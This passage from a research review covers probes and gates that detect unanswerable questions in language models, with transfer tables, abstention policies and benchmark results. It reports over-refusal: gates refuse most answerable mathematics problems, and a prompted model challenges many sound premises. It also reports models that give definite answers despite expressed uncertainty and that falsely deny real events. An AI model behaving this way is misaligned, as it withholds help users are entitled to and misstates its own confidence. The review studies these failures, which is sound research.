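Lavi and colleagues then applied the same directions to SelfAware and CREPE, where the problem is not information missing from a passage. The table gives F1 scores for the direction from each training set, with its original threshold and with a threshold reset on the new data.

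| Direction trained on | SelfAware, original threshold | SelfAware, reset threshold | CREPE, original threshold | CREPE, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| REPLIQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

These detectors are close to useless with their original thresholds, but they do substantially better on SelfAware once the thresholds are reset. If the test sets were balanced, and under the same bell-curve assumption as before, their F1 scores of 71 to 79 would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.79 to 0.87. A detector trained on missing passages therefore flags many questions about philosophy and the future. On CREPE, F1 scores of 59 to 62 would correspond to AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.67, so very little of the passage signal applies to false premises.

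Wagner's transfer results support the same conclusion. Probes trained on SelfAware separated CREPE's false-premise questions from its sound ones with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 across the five models, not far below those of hidden-state probes trained on CREPE. On Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe also separated questions about invented countries from questions about real ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. The country questions differ in vocabulary and genre from SelfAware's philosophical ones, so wording probably doesn't explain the transfer.

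Wagner concludes that the question sets share one answerability direction, but "overlapping directions" would be more accurate. Comparing the transfer figures for CREPE with the best hidden-state result for each model gives a cosine of about 0.55 to 0.68. This isn't much higher than the 0.45 to 0.49 between ignorance and unanswerability on SelfAware, and the difference may be sampling error. If so, false premises are about as far from known unknowns as known unknowns are from ordinary ignorance, which fits neither the simple one-signal thesis nor the simple two-signal thesis.

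Lavi and colleagues report that a 2025 method by Lovis Heindrich and others, which detects unanswerable questions with sparse-autoencoder features, worked on its training set but generalised inconsistently.

### Six question sets and six models

Kamiński and colleagues ran the largest comparison among kinds of unanswerability. They used two datasets for each of three kinds: SUM and UMWP for mathematics with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue for passages without the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ for known unknowns. They tested six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they trained a logistic regression on one, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and applied it unchanged to the other.

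Probes transferred well between datasets of the same kind, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets. Transfer between kinds depended on the layer. At one layer, probes transferred between mathematics and passages, in both directions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. After the researchers added MuSiQue and KUQ and chose the best common layer again, the range for mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 became 0.38 to 0.94. Probes trained on SelfAware transferred worst, scoring near chance on SUM, at 0.46 to 0.57, even though they separated SelfAware's own groups almost perfectly, at about 0.995.

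Before running the test, Kamiński and colleagues decided to count the kinds as separate if the average transfer AUROC was at most 0.65 or was at least 0.20 below the average AUROC within a set. Four of the six models met this rule, and all six did when the layer was chosen from the training set alone. Taken by itself, this result is the best evidence that there are several signals.

SelfAware's wording is again a problem, and so is KUQ's. A word-count classifier trained on either dataset separates the other's groups with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91, without access to a model. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence about known unknowns. The wording can also hide a shared signal, because a SelfAware probe that learns mainly to recognise style will fail on SUM, where both versions of a problem have the same style.

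To test this, the researchers predicted each hidden state from the question's word counts, subtracted the prediction and trained the probes on the remainder. They also tried KUQ in place of SelfAware at two layers. Finally, for each model, they measured the angle between the known-unknowns direction and the mathematics and passage directions, and subtracted the angle between those two. A positive gap means that the known-unknowns direction is farther from the other two than they are from each other.

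| Model | SelfAware to SUM | SelfAware to SUM, wording removed | KUQ to SUM, at two layers | Angle gap | Angle gap after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52, 0.68 | +5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65, 0.65 | +8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74, 0.75 | +5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45, 0.45 | +6.2° | −2.4° |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60, 0.60 | +15.9° | +0.6° |
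| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59, 0.71 | +10.0° | +1.4° |

Removing the wording raised transfer in every model, and in three of them it rose from chance to between 0.77 and 0.80. In both Gemma models, the cleaned SelfAware probe worked better on mathematics, at 0.86 on average, than on transfers between SelfAware and KUQ, the other set of known unknowns. Whitening eliminated the angle gap in all six models. Transfer to SUM remained weak in Granite and, to a lesser extent, in Ministral and the smaller Qwen.

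Kamiński and colleagues call the question unresolved and make no claim about separation between kinds. This is a fair reading, but nearly all the corrections moved the results towards a shared signal, as one would expect if the original separation came largely from style. Subtracting word counts removes only the part of the wording that they capture, so a better control might show still more overlap. The subtraction could also remove part of the real signal, since questions about the future naturally contain words such as "will". Within SelfAware, the cleaned probes still reached 0.81 to 0.92.

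In another test, the researchers trained a probe on all but one kind of question and applied it to the kind left out. For the five models whose figures are legible in the published table, probes trained only on mathematics and passages scored 0.68 to 0.86 on known unknowns. The researchers treat these values as an upper limit because they chose the best layer after seeing the results.

A probe's threshold often fails to transfer even when its ranking does. Kamiński and colleagues turned the pooled probes into gates that replaced the model's reply with a refusal when the predicted probability that a question was unanswerable reached 0.5. For the smaller Qwen model and Granite, the gate refused 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although the ranking within each set was usually better than chance. They also tested four models on 2,368 single questions,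 where correct behavior meant refusing the unanswerable questions and answering the others correctly. The models behaved correctly 32% to 43% of the time without help and 52% to 61% with the gate. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did better, at 58% to 66%.

### The weight of the evidence

The strict one-signal thesis has the least support. It requires ignorance to look the same across subjects, but correctness probes trained on trivia don't work on mathematics. It also requires unsolved and unsolvable problems to look alike, and SUM's edited pairs cast doubt on that. Wagner's result that W groups with C is the most quoted evidence against the thesis, but it is probably the weakest because SelfAware draws on two sources.

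The claim that there are several separate signals is also too strong, at least for missing information and known unknowns. Detectors trained on passages work moderately well on SelfAware, and removing surface cues improves transfer between SelfAware and mathematics. The evidence for a separate signal is strongest for false premises, since transfer to CREPE never exceeds 0.70. But CREPE's noisy labels limit every detector, including those trained on it.

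The two-signal thesis is most plausible if the directions for ignorance and unanswerability overlap. In that case, a correctness predictor should rank unanswerable questions below correctly answered ones more often than chance, but less reliably than a detector trained on answerability. The shared component may be a tendency to decline, since instruction-tuned models learn to decline both when they lack a fact and when a question is flawed.

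Nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide between these accounts. It would train a probe on questions the model answers correctly (C) and wrongly (W), then use it to score unanswerable questions (U), with the same wording in all three groups. For example, the template "In what year did X win the Nobel Prize in Y?" could be filled with famous laureates, whose years a model usually gets right, and obscure ones, whose years it usually gets wrong. Pairing the same laureates with prizes they never won would give unanswerable questions about equally familiar people.

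| | Real prize | Prize the person never won |
|---|---|---|
| Famous laureate | Mostly C | U |
| Obscure laureate | Mostly W | U |

A predictor that has learned only familiarity would give the two cells in each row the same score. One that responds to whether an answer exists would score the right-hand column lower, even for famous names. With about 100 questions in each group, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.70 would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish a moderate overlap from none. Researchers could use the same questions for the reverse test, training on C and U and scoring W. They could then add the ignorance direction to the hidden state on famous false-premise questions and the unanswerability direction on obscure real ones, and see whether either makes the model decline for the right reason.

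Known unknowns are harder to match with answerable questions. KUQ's question about the top performing stock in 10 years could be paired with one about the top performing stock 10 years ago, but the tense would reveal which one is answerable. To prevent this, the set would also need answerable questions about the future, such as the date of the next total solar eclipse, and unanswerable ones about the past.

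## Using a correctness predictor and an answerability detector together

If the internal signals for ignorance and unanswerability only partly overlap, a system that uses both should make fewer mistakes than one that uses either alone. If an answerability detector estimates the probability A that a question has an answer, and a correctness predictor estimates the probability B that the model will answer correctly if an answer exists, the chance of a correct answer is A × B. A question about an obscure laureate's real prize might have A = 0.95 and B = 0.60, while the question about Einstein's chemistry prize might have A = 0.60 and B = 0.95, so the combined estimate would be 0.57 for both.

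Whether the system should treat these two questions alike depends on what each mistake costs. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer to an answerable question cost w, and any answer to an unanswerable question cost u. Answering is worthwhile if

A × B − w × A × (1 − B) − u × (1 − A) > 0

If both costs are 1, the left side is 0.14 for both questions, so the system should answer both. If u rises to 3, the left side is 0.04 for the laureate and −0.66 for Einstein, so the system should answer only the question about the laureate. A threshold on A × B is enough when the costs are equal, but the system needs A and B separately when they differ.

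### Four ways to decide

Setting one threshold on the correctness predictor is the option that takes the least work. It requires no training on unanswerable questions, although the developer still needs some of them to check how often the predictor approves the model's answers to them. It suits a system whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions, or whose model reliably corrects false premises on its own.

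With two thresholds, the system answers only if a question passes both. The developer has to collect unanswerable questions to train the detector, and the extra threshold blocks some correct answers. In return, the developer can limit each kind of mistake separately. The system can also respond differently depending on which score is low, for example by looking up a fact when B is low and asking for clarification when A is low. This option makes most sense when one mistake is much worse than the other.

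A learned score, such as a logistic regression on both signals, needs the same data. It can keep more correct answers, because a very high value of one signal can make up for a middling value of the other. But a low combined score doesn't show whether to look something up or question the premise. A learned score is a good choice when the two mistakes are about equally bad and the system can only answer or decline.

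The developer can also add unanswerable questions to the predictor's own training data and label them as failures. The predictor then estimates A × B directly, and the system computes only one score. But that score depends on the mix of training questions. Suppose half of them were unanswerable, but only a tenth of users' questions are. A question with A = 0.5 under the training mix has A = 0.9 in use. If B is 0.8, the predictor gives 0.40 when the true chance of a correct answer is 0.72. A developer can rescale a separate detector's output for the new mix, but can't do this reliably for the merged score, because 0.40 could come from many combinations of A and B.

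### Training on unanswerable questions

Nobody appears to have published the simplest test of this last option, which would train the same correctness predictor with and without unanswerable questions. The closest work trains the language model itself to respond differently. Deng and colleagues started with 20 hand-written pairs, each with an answerable question and an unanswerable version. One unanswerable question asks what animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, which actually has a fruit-like design there. Using these pairs as examples, the model rewrote 5,568 answerable questions to be unanswerable and explained why each new question had no answer. A model that can't recognise unanswerable questions judges them poorly, so the researchers asked it only how much each new question and explanation differed from the original question and answer, and discarded those that differed too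 little.

They then fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-2 7B on the remaining pairs. These models detected unanswerable questions better than models trained with R-Tuning, whose labels come from the model's own mistakes. This suggests that models learn something from examples of unanswerable questions that they don't learn from their own errors. But the test covered the same four kinds of question as the training (incomplete, about the future, incorrect and ambiguous), so it gives little evidence about other kinds.

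The choice of unanswerable examples matters too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained two answerability detectors on the same questions and labels. They trained one with each unanswerable question paired with a passage that lacked the answer, and the other with no passage for those questions. On new SQuAD 2.0 articles, the detector trained with passages had an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.923 and 0.904 for the other. They calibrated both detectors on the same examples, and changing the threshold can't close the gap because AUROC measures ranking. The advantage reversed in some settings, including a difference-of-averages detector for Gemma, so the result isn't general. Still, a predictor trained on obviously defective questions may learn little about plausible ones.

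Labelling every failure the same way also hides its cause. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing benchmarks, that they classify the question without identifying why a particular model can't answer it.

### Wagner's two-threshold policy

Wagner tested a two-threshold policy on SelfAware, using answer-confidence as the correctness predictor and a regression on hidden states as the answerability detector. The goal was to answer as many as possible of the questions the model gets right (C), while answering at most 15% of unanswerable questions (U) and at most 50% of the answerable questions the model gets wrong (W).

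Thresholds chosen to meet a limit on one set of questions may exceed it on another. Wagner therefore trained the regression and chose the thresholds on one part of the data, froze them, and counted mistakes on a separate certification part. The policy passes only if an upper bound on each error rate, and not just the observed rate, is within its limit. The bound is the largest true rate at which a count this low would still occur 5% of the time. If the policy answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, the bound p satisfies

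(1 − p)^41 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.07. On Llama 3.1 8B the policy answered none of 41 U questions and 3 of 18 W questions, so the bounds were 7% and 38%. Both are within the limits, and the two guarantees hold together with at least 90% confidence. A third part of the data then shows how many correct answers the policy keeps.

Wagner ran the same procedure on a threshold for each score alone and on a learned combination of the two. The table shows how many correct answers each policy kept on the test part, calculated from the published percentages. An asterisk marks the policies that passed certification.

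| Policy | Gemma 2 2B (of 8) | Qwen2.5 3B (of 8) | Qwen2.5 7B (of 11) | Llama 3.1 8B (of 16) | Qwen2.5 14B (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence only | 1* | 3 | 3* | 5* | 7 |
| Answerability only | 4 | 1 | 6* | 7* | 6* |
| Learned combination | 7* | 6 | 8 | 13* | 8 |
| Two thresholds | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12* | 8* |

On Llama, two thresholds kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for answer-confidence alone. The learned combination kept 81%, which is one more correct answer than the two thresholds kept. On the largest Qwen model, two thresholds kept 47%. According to Wagner's abstract, this is the only policy that certifies on that model, but in the detailed results the answerability threshold also certifies, keeping 35%, or two fewer correct answers.

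These test sets are too small for fine comparisons. The exact 95% interval for 12 correct answers out of 16 runs from about 48% to 93%. Certification can also depend on a single question. No policy passed on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model because each one answered 1 of 28 unanswerable questions, which puts the bound at 16%. The bound would have been 10% if they had answered none.

Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits for four of the models to check how much the results depended on the split. For Llama, the two-threshold policy passed certification in 68 of them, with average coverage of 59%, well below the 75% in the main result. For the other three models, it passed in only 18 to 32. When a policy did pass, its rate of answering U questions on the test part never exceeded the limit, and its rate for W questions did so in at most 1 of 18 cases. The published replication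 doesn't include the 14-billion-parameter model, so that model's 47% comes from one split.

The 50% limit on W is also loose. No two-threshold policy was certified at a limit of 20% or 30% for any model. More data would help, since even a perfect record on 18 W questions gives a bound of 15%. To certify that a system answers at most 1% of unanswerable questions, a developer would need about 300 of them, and the system would have to answer none.

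CREPE is a harder test than SelfAware because the wording of its questions gives fewer clues about whether they are answerable. On CREPE, Wagner used the hidden-state detector alone and required it to approve at most 15% of false-premise questions. The detector met this limit on four of five models, but it approved only 9% to 27% of the test questions without false premises, because it separates the two kinds of question poorly on CREPE.

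### Deciding when to challenge a premise

When the detector flags a question, a system can ask the model to look for a mistake in the question instead of declining to answer. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of which had been used to train the detector. The model explicitly challenged no premises when simply asked to answer. After a second prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case wrongly objecting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

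Wagner then used the probe to choose the prompt for each question, with a threshold that sent 35% of questions to the challenging prompt.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B, false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B, sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B, false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B, sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the challenging prompt | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Use it on a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
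| Use it when the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe clearly helps, but Wagner's claim that it roughly triples the precision of the challenges is too strong. With equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, precision for Llama rises from 74/(74 + 57), or 56%, to 42/(42 + 14), or 75%. In CREPE, only about a quarter of questions have a false premise. At that rate, precision would rise from 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would still target sound questions.

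Many of the challenges also misidentified the mistake. Wagner compared them with CREPE's reference corrections, using a model that judges whether one text supports another. Under the prompt that always asks for a challenge, 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched the reference. If the same share holds for the questions the probe selected, about 22% of false premises would get an explicit and correct challenge. The judging model missed some good corrections that used different words, so the real figure may be higher.

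The model therefore needs to know what is wrong with a false premise as well as that the premise is false, and the probe doesn't provide that information.

### Detecting without declining

A model may answer a question even when a probe can detect from its activations that the question is unanswerable. In one informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a middle layer separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. Some refusals of answerable questions may have been sensible, since the model gets many of those questions wrong.

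The unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway were, on average, slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than those it declined, so a faint signal doesn't seem to explain the failures. However, SelfAware's wording inflates the probe's accuracy, and a 3-billion-parameter model classified which replies counted as declining, with only 15 checked by a human.

*Two Refusals or One?* tests more directly whether such a signal controls behaviour. In a Llama model, a probe identified with perfect accuracy which held-out prompts called for abstention through lack of knowledge, but removing the corresponding direction from the hidden states had only a weak effect. Removing the direction for safety refusals cut those refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention through lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change within sampling error. The two directions were nearly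 at right angles. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore do little to make it decline unanswerable ones.

### Gates against simple prompts

If the model doesn't use the signal, a developer can build a gate that uses it to override the reply. Kamiński and colleagues' gate improved on an unassisted model for single questions but did worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary. One problem was excessive refusal. With the smaller Qwen model and a threshold of 0.5, the gate refused 86% of the unanswerable questions and 64% of the answerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered these rates to 78% and 48% and raised the share of correct behaviour to 60.3%, still below the 63.6% that the instruction achieved. With Granite, the gate also did worse than the instruction at every threshold they tried.

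The gate could still have been useful in conversation, where the model can ask for a missing fact. Kamiński and colleagues tested this on their 423 conversations. The model asked a clarifying question whenever a probe trained on other conversations indicated that information was missing, and a simulated user replied with one of the facts not yet revealed. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

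| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate with the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Random gate, asking equally often | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Restating all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

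The probe gate helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen, and made no reliable difference for Ministral. The comparison with the random gate shows that the probe's questions were well timed, with 74% to 88% coming when information was missing. But a better detector would have added little, and even a gate that used the labels themselves left Qwen worse off than no gate. Answering too early did little harm in these conversations because the model usually revised its answer when the missing facts arrived. Restating the user's messages worked better than the gate for all four models, although the difference was negligible for Ministral.

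Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a more favourable result with reading comprehension. The model wrote an answer to each of SQuAD 2.0's 11,873 development questions, and a detector then decided whether to keep it or replace it with an abstention. This raised Gemma 2 9B's F1 score from 70.65 to 78.85. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose only from 81.51 to 82.70, which could be chance. The prompt already told both models to abstain when the passage lacked the answer, and the detector had more to correct in Gemma, which scored much lower without it.

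They also tried a gate that used only the probability the model gave to the prescribed abstention reply, with no access to hidden states. It scored 78.12 for Gemma and 81.67 for Qwen, about a point below the hidden-state gate. Combining the two signals raised the scores to 79.69 and 83.82. Both signals concern answerability, so these results don't show whether adding a correctness predictor would help, but they suggest that developers should try the simpler output signal before they build a probe.

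### Abstention across benchmarks and newer models

The value of a separate detector depends on how often models answer unanswerable questions without one. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets that cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They measured how often 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, abstained when they should have. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters performed about equally well.

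Models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting one such model reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for verifiably correct answers push models towards definite replies. In another model family, abstention got worse at the training stage that used such rewards, which supports this explanation. As in Kamiński and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped substantially. A small language model judged all the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

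The benchmark isn't designed to evaluate the two-signal policies above. As *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out, it has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable, so a researcher would first have to split the answerable questions into C and W for each model.

All these models are now old, and results from September 2026 show a wider spread. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answers to groups of reading-comprehension questions and removes two of every five answers, so that some questions have no correct option. Models still answered between 17% and 100% of these questions. Seven of the eight open-weight models, which have 7 to 120 billion parameters, answered at least 87%. Greater accuracy didn't guarantee more abstention. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate, but the shares they answered differed by 42 percentage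 points. Even the strongest model, which answered 17% in reading comprehension, answered 54% when the questions were medical and included images.

Much of the failure disappeared when the list included an explicit "none" option. The share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell to between 10% and 56%, although ten of the eleven models also declined more of the answerable ones. Some of the apparent need for a detector therefore comes from the format, so a hidden-state detector for a current model should be compared with the same model given a clear way to decline.

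*DeclineCraft* (2026) uses questions based on web pages published after the models' training data ends. Without access to a search tool, models denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to these questions, and 9 of 14 model families did so more often than they abstained. The events on those pages presumably happened, so these denials may be false. A gate trained on ordinary false-premise questions could approve such a denial as a successful correction, when the model should have said it had no information about the event.
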